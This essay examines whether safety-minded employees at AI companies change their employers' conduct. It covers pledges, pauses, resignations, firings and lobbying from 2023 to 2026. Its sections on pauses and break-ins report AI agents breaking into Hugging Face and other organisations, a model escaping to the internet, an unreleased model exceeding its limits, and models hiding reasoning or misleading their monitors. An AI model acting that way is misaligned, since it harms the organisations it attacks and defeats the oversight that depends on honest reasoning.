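In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, and they gave themselves four years to solve the problem. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. This promise was useful because safety researchers need computing power for their experiments and have to compete for it with product teams.

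The promise was less generous than it sounded. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, which was a fixed amount. If OpenAI's total had tripled in a year, that amount would have been less than 7% of it. OpenAI also didn't say when in the four years the team would get its share.

Even so, OpenAI apparently fell well short. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for computing power. Sutskever left at the same time. OpenAI then closed the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved the remaining members to other research groups.

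Fortune's sources may have had grievances, but Leike made much the same complaint under his own name. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how much computing power the team used.

The short-lived team did some substantive research. In one experiment, it trained GPT-4 on answers from GPT-2, a far weaker model, and found that GPT-4 often did better than GPT-2. The experiment was a small-scale version of people trying to supervise a system smarter than they are. Some of this research continued at Anthropic, where Leike went on to lead similar work. Closing the team therefore reduced safety research less than it might seem, although OpenAI lost two of the people best placed to argue for more of it.

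The failed firing may have contributed, because after November 2023 the team's most senior advocate had lost his board seat and much of his influence. If a team's budget depends on one person's standing, the team could lose its funding when that person loses influence.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels of danger, loosely based on the rules for laboratories that handle germs, and listed the safeguards required at each level. If the models became too capable for the available safeguards, Anthropic would stop training more powerful ones until the safeguards caught up.

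The policy changed what Anthropic did at least once. In May 2025 the company couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It therefore released the model with stricter protections, including filters against dangerous questions. But it met the matching security standard partly by narrowing it about a week before the release, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated thieves among Anthropic's own staff.

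In version 3.0 of its safety policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company now says it would delay dangerous work while it has a significant lead, but not necessarily if a competitor is close behind. It has replaced the old promise with published safety goals and regular risk reports.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TIME that it would not help anyone for the company to stop training models while its competitors continued. Anthropic also argued that tests had proved too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had not followed with rules of their own, and that no company could implement the strictest safeguards alone.

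This argument has some merit, because a company that must halt if it finds a danger has a reason not to find one, and a more flexible policy might produce more honest reports. But Anthropic's rivals were close behind in 2023 too, and the promise was valuable because it applied even when keeping it would hurt the company. Sabina Nong, a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, concluded that companies are "just going to take back their promises more and more" (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*).

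OpenAI attached similar conditions to its commitments, and Google DeepMind and Meta completely abandoned their pledges to pause. Anthropic and these three companies had quite different staff, yet all four weakened their promises, which suggests that competition mattered more than who worked there. Anthropic did keep a conditional pledge to pause, unlike Google DeepMind and Meta, but nobody knows whether that difference would last if the pledge were tested.

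In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi summarises the conclusion: progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

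Sam McCandlish, a founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report on where the company stood in relation to the policy. He defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. That is a fair reason, but it means that the people who would be worse off if the rule were enforced also control most of the evidence about whether it applies.

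### A rule that held

In the same month that it gave up its pledge to pause, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its models. It lost the contract because it kept to its rules against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

Staff probably had some part in this. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that Anthropic's researchers complicated its later efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. But the chief executive had publicly committed to the same limits, so he might have refused even without pressure from staff.

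The rules were also too narrow to cover AI that helps a person choose targets. When reports linked Claude to an American strike on a girls' school in Iran, Dario Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used it, but that even using it in the strike would not have broken Anthropic's rules, because a human had made the final decision.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

The companies' accidents had a more visible effect in 2026 than their safety policies did. In July, agents running in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack. On 18 August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

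The break-in is the obvious cause. It was public and embarrassing, and even a company with no safety researchers would have had reason to tighten its security. OpenAI's rules probably contributed too. Reuters reported that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model, Astra, would reach the "critical" level of danger in its safety framework. Reuters also reported that OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. Staff had to write the framework and run the tests before managers could apply it. The tests and framework may also explain why OpenAI stopped training instead of just fixing the security flaw, but there is no direct evidence of this.

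The September pause followed a second escape. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, blocked their internet access, and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October.

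This pause made the systems somewhat safer, unlike most of the delays in this history. It lasted less than two weeks, and OpenAI decided for itself when to end it. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, where Buck Shlegeris works, reported that a separate review had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

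### The model OpenAI did not release

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of staff influence. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers.

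In this case, insiders found a fault before the public saw the model, and managers gave up a product because of it. No outsider could have run those tests. But the managers heard the warning a week after the second escape, when regulators and journalists were watching the company closely and releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have been a large legal risk. The researchers probably determined which model OpenAI held back, but the incidents may well be the reason managers acted on the warning.

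Researchers were also scarce that autumn, which gave them leverage. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to take safety seriously to keep their best researchers. Curi's sources also gave a different explanation, that executives were adapting to political hostility and expected regulation whatever they did. All these pressures pushed executives in the same direction in September, so this case can't show how much each one mattered.

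Shelving a model also removes only some of the danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates described models far more powerful than the public ones. Some insiders wanted to keep such models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson objected to the first idea, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

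### Anthropic's two delays

On 30 July Anthropic announced that Claude had broken into three organisations' computer systems during badly configured tests. On 31 August it said it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside firms and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for several weeks.

These incidents caused the pause, but Anthropic's staff had found them by reviewing 141,000 test runs. They probably did the review because of what had just happened at OpenAI. Still, a company with nobody assigned to look would not have found the incidents, and so would not have paused.

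The second delay is harder to explain. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone training its next model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that he wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that he said no particular incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) adds that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei called the delays costly.

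*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pressure Anthropic was under. Days before the company's stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the debut, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that Amodei promised at the opening ceremony to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing models. He would have looked foolish if he had changed nothing after saying that in front of new shareholders.

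Safety-minded staff could have influenced this decision in several ways. They had been warning about the speed of progress for months, and Amodei largely agreed with them. He had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security, and the latest transfers included senior leaders. He also said he would extend the delay if the work wasn't good enough by January. No published rule seems to have required any of this.

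Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One day's price is weak evidence, but it makes the delay look less like a sacrifice. Amodei was more hesitant about a measure that could have slowed Anthropic for longer. He proposed that the industry wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but offered to try only a 14-day wait at Anthropic.

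### Comparing the companies' grades

If safety-minded staff improve a company's conduct, companies with more of them should do better in independent ratings, and they appear to. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got Cs, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, where an A is worth 4.

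The companies differ least in their plans for keeping very powerful AI under control, where the danger is greatest. The best grade for those plans was D+, compared with B+ for sharing information. So the leading companies differ from the others mostly in how much they tell people.

Some of that is built into the index. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and the experts worked from public documents and the companies' own answers. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* notes that xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. The Future of Life Institute (2025) attributed the gap in the previous edition partly to limited disclosure. A company that takes precautions without describing them will get a worse grade than it deserves, though a company may well be silent because it has taken no precautions.

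Safety staff also write many of the documents that the experts grade, so hiring fifty people to test models and publish reports will raise a company's grade even if managers ignore every report. The top companies also have other advantages. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, asked whether the top three did well because they were American or because they were the richest and had been at it longest, but he declined to guess.

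Staffing figures don't help much, because Anthropic and others dispute the estimate in Mint that about 3% of employees work full time on safety. At 3%, Anthropic would have had about 160 full-time safety staff, and moving 100 more people into safety work would increase that number by more than half. But the same move would barely change the count if, as Anthropic says, safety is part of everyone's work.

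A high grade also doesn't measure how dangerous a company's models are. Anthropic can have the best precautions in the industry and still pose the greatest risk if its models are the most powerful. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to "get everyone killed". The article also cites former employees who said Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its culture of safety as it grew to more than 5,000 people.

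### Counting the break-ins

Incidents might seem a better test than grades, because they measure what went wrong and not what companies wrote down. KTVU lists break-ins at four companies in 2026:

| Company | What its models did | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face in July, using stolen credentials and an unknown flaw | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents |
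| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations during tests | Anthropic searched its records and announced the result on 30 July |
| Meta | Broke into another company during a test by the security firm Irregular | The case was public by 5 August, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration |
| Google | Broke into three companies in May during a test, in one case by guessing passwords | Google disclosed it on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked |

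This count is a poor way to compare the companies, because it ignores the scale of each incident and may leave some out. Anthropic and Google have three times as many incidents as OpenAI and Meta, but the attack on Hugging Face alone involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Reuters reported a fourth incident at Anthropic in September. Other attacks may not have been traced to any company. When agents tried to break into a Canadian government website, the research group Transluce thought that they behaved like OpenAI's but would not confidently say they were.

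A count of break-ins also means little without the number of runs reviewed. Three organisations were broken into in 141,000 runs, or one per 47,000. A company that reviewed a tenth as many runs would probably have found fewer break-ins even if its models behaved just as badly. xAI is not on the list, which could mean that its models did not break into any organisation or that nobody checked.

More safety staff could even increase the number of break-ins, because most of them happened while companies were testing how well their models could hack. A company that never ran such tests would have avoided those accidents, but would also know less about what its models could do. This doesn't excuse the engineers who left the tests connected to the internet, but it means a bad record can come from careless safety work as well as from a lack of it.

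How each company found out is more informative than the totals. Anthropic's first break-in happened in April, according to Anadolu Agency, so the company took at least as long as OpenAI and nearly as long as Google to tell the public. But Anthropic's staff searched for the break-ins, while Google published only after a journalist asked. Google's staff may already have been preparing a disclosure, and a single inquiry is weak evidence of how a company treats the people who find its faults.

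## Letters, resignations and dismissals at AI companies

Since 2018, staff at AI companies who thought their managers were ignoring a danger have signed open letters, resigned in public and talked to outsiders. Their employers often changed something soon afterwards, but other people were usually pressing for the same change.

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, is still the standard example of a successful staff protest. After employees protested in 2018, Google gave up the contract and published principles that ruled out work on weapons. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors, including Palantir, and in February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles. The protest ended Google's work on the contract and shaped its written rules for more than six years, but it probably did little to slow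 the Pentagon.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the week that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, Vox revealed that departing staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreements. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in its governance division, had refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his wealth. Within a week OpenAI dropped the terms and told former employees that it would not enforce them.

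Few acts of dissent have had such a clear result. OpenAI withdrew exactly the terms the press had exposed, and it had no other obvious reason to do so that week. But the terms were easy to drop because doing so didn't delay any product.

Kokotajlo then helped organise the "Right to Warn" letter, published on 4 June. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024) describes a group of nine current and former OpenAI employees, joined by one current and one former Google DeepMind employee. The group asked AI companies to stop banning criticism, to let staff report dangers anonymously to boards and regulators, and not to punish people who went public when nothing else had worked. Several current OpenAI employees endorsed the letter anonymously because they feared retaliation.

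OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed debate, but made no commitments. Its later policy on raising concerns still didn't guarantee the protections requested in the letter.

### The call to pace the frontier

Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported another round of warnings and resignations in February 2026. One Anthropic researcher left partly to write poetry. These people were predicting trouble, but by late July the public knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the next protest was much larger.

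On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to help develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Anthropic joined them as a company, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Employers rarely sign their own staff's petitions, but this one was easier to sign because its signatories asked only for the means to slow down. Some later reports nevertheless described it as a call for a slowdown.

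Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, published on 26 August, shocked him. On 7 September he announced his resignation in a long social media post, writing that neither company was acting responsibly.

Others had left AI companies, mostly OpenAI, with similar warnings. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time two senior employees who were staying at Anthropic publicly backed much of what the departing researcher said. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that more senior employees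 were more concerned.

These opinions were not new. In a 2022 survey, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance that people losing control of AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, though the question did not specify a ten-year period. But Anthropic could hardly portray Coxon as ill-informed when Hubinger, its head of alignment science, agreed with him. Hubinger seems to have kept his job, since Mills still described him as the company's alignment lead in late November.

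Five days after Coxon's post, Dario Amodei published his essay calling for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman agreed with him the same day. Coxon may have made the essay more urgent, but he can't have been the main cause. Anthropic had already backed the July petition, and both companies had paused some training in August because of their models' break-ins. The essay's detailed proposals also probably took more than five days to write.

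There is clearer evidence of the petition's influence. Jasmine Wang, a researcher at OpenAI, had coined the word "pacing" for this kind of slowdown, according to a letter she later wrote with two colleagues. Amodei put the word in his title. His use of it shows that executives were listening to researchers, but not that anyone trained a model more slowly as a result.

David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, explained his resignation in The Atlantic under the headline "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Business Today's summary, he wanted AI companies to stop relying on trial and error and to adopt safeguards like those in nuclear power and aviation. He thought new laws would not be enough. It is hard to connect any decision at OpenAI with his essay. But a company takes much longer to change its culture than to delete a clause from a contract, so outsiders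 might have seen nothing for months even if managers had agreed with all of it.

### Lobbying and political money

Researchers and other employees at OpenAI told Curi that they had also helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. By the start of October, OpenAI had backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

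This was a change for OpenAI. In early September Alex Bores, a New York legislator, had accused it of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in states including Massachusetts, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

OpenAI said that it welcomed internal debate, but that its policy positions depended on what it saw in its technology and how fast it was advancing. Researchers had a reason to exaggerate their influence, and OpenAI, which negotiates with governments, had a reason to play it down. Both accounts could be partly true, because the same incidents alarmed the staff and the executives. According to Curi, the executives also wanted to shape the rules they now expected.

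Meta is a rough comparison. It took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics for the midterm elections, according to a post by the reporter Teddy Schleifer quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Curi's account of rebellious researchers covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. If a company without a visible revolt withdrew the same amount in the same season, Brockman may well have changed his plan for political reasons too. The California audit bill is better evidence of staff influence, because OpenAI had opposed similar rules elsewhere only weeks before.

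### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October the press reported that OpenAI had fired Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, three outspoken safety researchers. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The dispute grew out of differing views on how models should reason. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it to catch bad behaviour. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper that urged companies to keep this reasoning readable. In the summer of 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing designs that could let models reason for longer while writing down less.

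Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI, wrote a similar one in August and discussed it with a board member. He says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Greenblatt also worked on that investigation.

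On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. The company's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

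Balesni, Korbak and Wang say OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them and put none of them in writing. By their account, the company told Balesni that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, Korbak that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. Wang replied that she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, had opened one sensitive message by mistake and had reported it at once. All three deny sharing secrets, and Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information. Balesni calls the official reasons a pretext in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

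OpenAI says the three repeatedly broke clear rules on sensitive information, and that the breaches went beyond their work with outside evaluators. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes the company's denial that the firings were related to raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the use of Signal, an unapproved app, was one reason for the firings but not the only one. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

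Rob Wiblin, who hosts 80,000 Hours' podcast, thinks OpenAI's reasons for the firings were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though it fired everyone at once. That isn't conclusive, because one inquiry can find different breaches by three colleagues, and simultaneous meetings are an ordinary way to stop people from warning each other. OpenAI also had a legitimate secret to protect, and Anthropic likewise forbids its staff to tell METR's evaluators about model designs.

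But the leak concerned the kind of design that the researchers had criticised, so investigators would have suspected them whether or not they were guilty. OpenAI had also fired people over outside contacts before. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that in 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, of the superalignment team, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner later said that his supposed leak was a document of safety ideas that he had sent to outside researchers for comments. We know what General Groves wanted when he looked for evidence against Leo Szilard because Groves's letters are now public, but we don't have OpenAI's records to show what it wanted.

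The three wrote to OpenAI's safety leaders that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and Korbak said some feared talking to outsiders or raising concerns at all. This is second-hand evidence from people with a grievance, but it is easy to believe, because employees can't tell which conversations are safe if the company won't say what the breach was. That would be true even if OpenAI was entirely right about the three.

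Employees' warnings could be useful. Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information* cites a New York Times report that employees had told executives about weak security and monitoring before some of the agents escaped.

Balesni had also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to cut METR off, but it did not. METR's first investigation had lasted six days at OpenAI's offices, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. On 22 October OpenAI announced that it had run a further trial with people from METR and Redwood working inside the company, though METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. OpenAI also said it agreed with the researchers that the whole industry, itself included, needed to commit to keeping models' reasoning visible, but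 it did not yet make that commitment.

### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains the main American protections written for AI whistleblowers. Anthropic supported the bill, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. The law forbids developers of the most powerful models to punish certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest companies must also give staff an anonymous way to report such dangers and keep anyone who uses it informed. Employees who win a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

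The law protects only people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the power to act. The law doesn't protect reports to journalists or to groups like METR. So even if OpenAI fired Balesni and Korbak only for talking too freely to METR, this part of the law might not help them.

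The threshold is also high. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee worried about something smaller has to rely on general laws, such as California's protection for people who report suspected lawbreaking.

The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. They can also protect someone who goes to the press after the authorities fail to act. In the United States, federal law protects employees of listed companies, now including Anthropic's, who report suspected fraud against shareholders. But a company that warns its shareholders about a danger can legally carry on, so the law doesn't cover most of what Coxon complained about. By mid-October Congress had not passed an AI law, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to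 US lawmakers*.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing lawmakers a draft of such a law. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* sets out the terms. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent danger of harm that met the threshold in California's law, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or the model escaping its developer's control. To block one, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could halt a model on its own. Independent evaluators would inspect the companies, which could pay them directly. The law would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

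Wiblin described what the draft would require to stop a dangerous training run. The commerce secretary would have to sign off on a detailed case, show that the risk was imminent and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The order to stop would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. He thought it unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would count as imminent.

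The draft also contained a clause about states' power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Nothing in the leaked text connected this clause to the part that overrides state law, but critics saw no purpose for it except to remove that power. Eight states were already suing OpenAI in their courts to halt further testing of advanced models until the company had adequate safeguards.

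thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, collected the reactions. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does. Bores pointed out that it was weaker than Anthropic's own proposals from June, when the company had said that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder. He called it a fairly reasonable bill and more than other leading companies had offered, though weaker in key ways than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before the House of Representatives.

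Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He said the harm threshold came from California's law and the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse. He also pointed out that a court could stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, and thezvi accepted that this was a big improvement.

Anthropic had good reason to fear abuse. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks in June. But Wiblin noted that the draft could have let state attorneys general petition the same court. That would have kept the judge as a check on a hostile president without leaving the decision to bring a case to one official in his administration.

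Cimino promised to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate whether companies can shut a model down. Wiblin objected that states still could not order a halt themselves. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but described it as a failure of communication. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, quotes him as saying on 30 November that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

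The public criticism came mostly from outside Anthropic, and nobody has shown how many employees objected internally. Anthropic had shared the draft with only a few congressional offices, so most of its staff probably had no chance to object before the leak. Amodei wrote his November essay when power in Washington was about to change hands, which made a weak federal law less likely anyway. The episode is good evidence that a company full of people worried about AI can still lobby for rules that many safety advocates consider dangerous, but weak evidence that those people corrected the company's position.

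### Divided insiders

Mills's 24 November report on Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models also described how worried and divided the companies' staff were. Many no longer believed that anyone could safely release the most powerful models, though some thought the problems were fixable. Several said that executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. Researchers said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

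IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes two Democrats who responded the same day. Congressman Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from these employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the next year to act.

Six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model. Anthropic's spokesperson had already mentioned a delay to one model's training when replying to Mills. Unless that was a different delay, Anthropic had made the decision before the article appeared. Staff may still have influenced it privately in the preceding weeks.

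Safety-minded employees also disagree about what they want. Lotz recalls an earlier report that some Anthropic employees had come to believe humanity would safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control. Others strongly dispute this, and Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. Employees who expect a safe handover and employees who want to stop training may both have joined Anthropic out of concern about AI, but they are unlikely to threaten to resign over the same demand.

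### Why companies listen, and when they might stop

The talent shortage Belfield described in 2020 still gives top researchers leverage. Curi reports that competition for the best of them pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and that companies largely let them criticise rivals and discuss the race online. These researchers also have credibility that outsiders lack. People outside the industry had been giving figures similar to Hubinger's 10% estimate for years, but his made news because of his job.

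Their wealth partly weakens this leverage. Anthropic's stock market debut raised $81 billion, according to KTVU, and its employees hold shares worth an estimated average of about $44 million each, though senior staff surely hold much more and junior staff much less. Employees who have sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford to resign, but those still waiting to receive shares have a reason to stay and keep quiet. Bad news can also reduce the value of colleagues' shares. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time in early trading on the day Mills's report came out, although the fall could have had other causes.

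Confidentiality limits what a dissenter can prove. Coxon could tell the public what he and his colleagues believed, but he couldn't publish Anthropic's internal test results as evidence. Readers had to trust him, which is why Hubinger and Marks made such a difference.

Automated research may eventually remove staff's leverage altogether. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* summarises a report by Anthropic, which found that by August 2026 AI agents in its research groups were working 19 hours for every hour worked by a person. Junior employees had fallen from 27% to 9% of its technical hires. Hours are a poor measure of value, because an agent may spend many of them on work a good researcher would have skipped. For now, automation may even increase senior researchers' leverage, since each of them directs far more work than before.

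That would change if agents learned to direct the research themselves. A company could then lose half its researchers in a protest and hardly slow down. Junior staff would lose their leverage first, and if companies hire fewer of them, fewer people will become senior enough to be hard to replace. Staff who plan to use their leverage only when models become dangerous may have little left by then.

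### Leaving compared with staying

Public resignations have attracted the most attention. Joseph Rotblat had to hide his reasons when he left Los Alamos, so his departure persuaded nobody. Coxon gave his reasons publicly, and within days his colleagues and much of the press were discussing whether his employer might help cause human extinction.

It is harder to show that resignations changed what companies did. The best example is the end of OpenAI's exit agreements, which former employees and journalists brought about. Employees who stayed can reasonably claim to have changed OpenAI's position on state audits, though the evidence is largely their own account. Staff who stay can also ask for changes that are too technical for newspapers to cover. For example, the proposal to keep models' reasoning readable came from people who knew which designs companies were considering.

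In 2026 those who resigned also depended on people still inside the companies. METR's report helped convince Coxon to resign. Korbak had been METR's technical contact inside OpenAI and had argued internally for giving it more access. Hubinger and Marks, who were still at Anthropic, then vouched for Coxon's warning. If all of OpenAI's worried researchers had resigned in June, the public would still have heard about the attack, because Hugging Face had itself detected the break-in. But METR might have seen less of what the agents did, and Coxon might have had less reason to resign.
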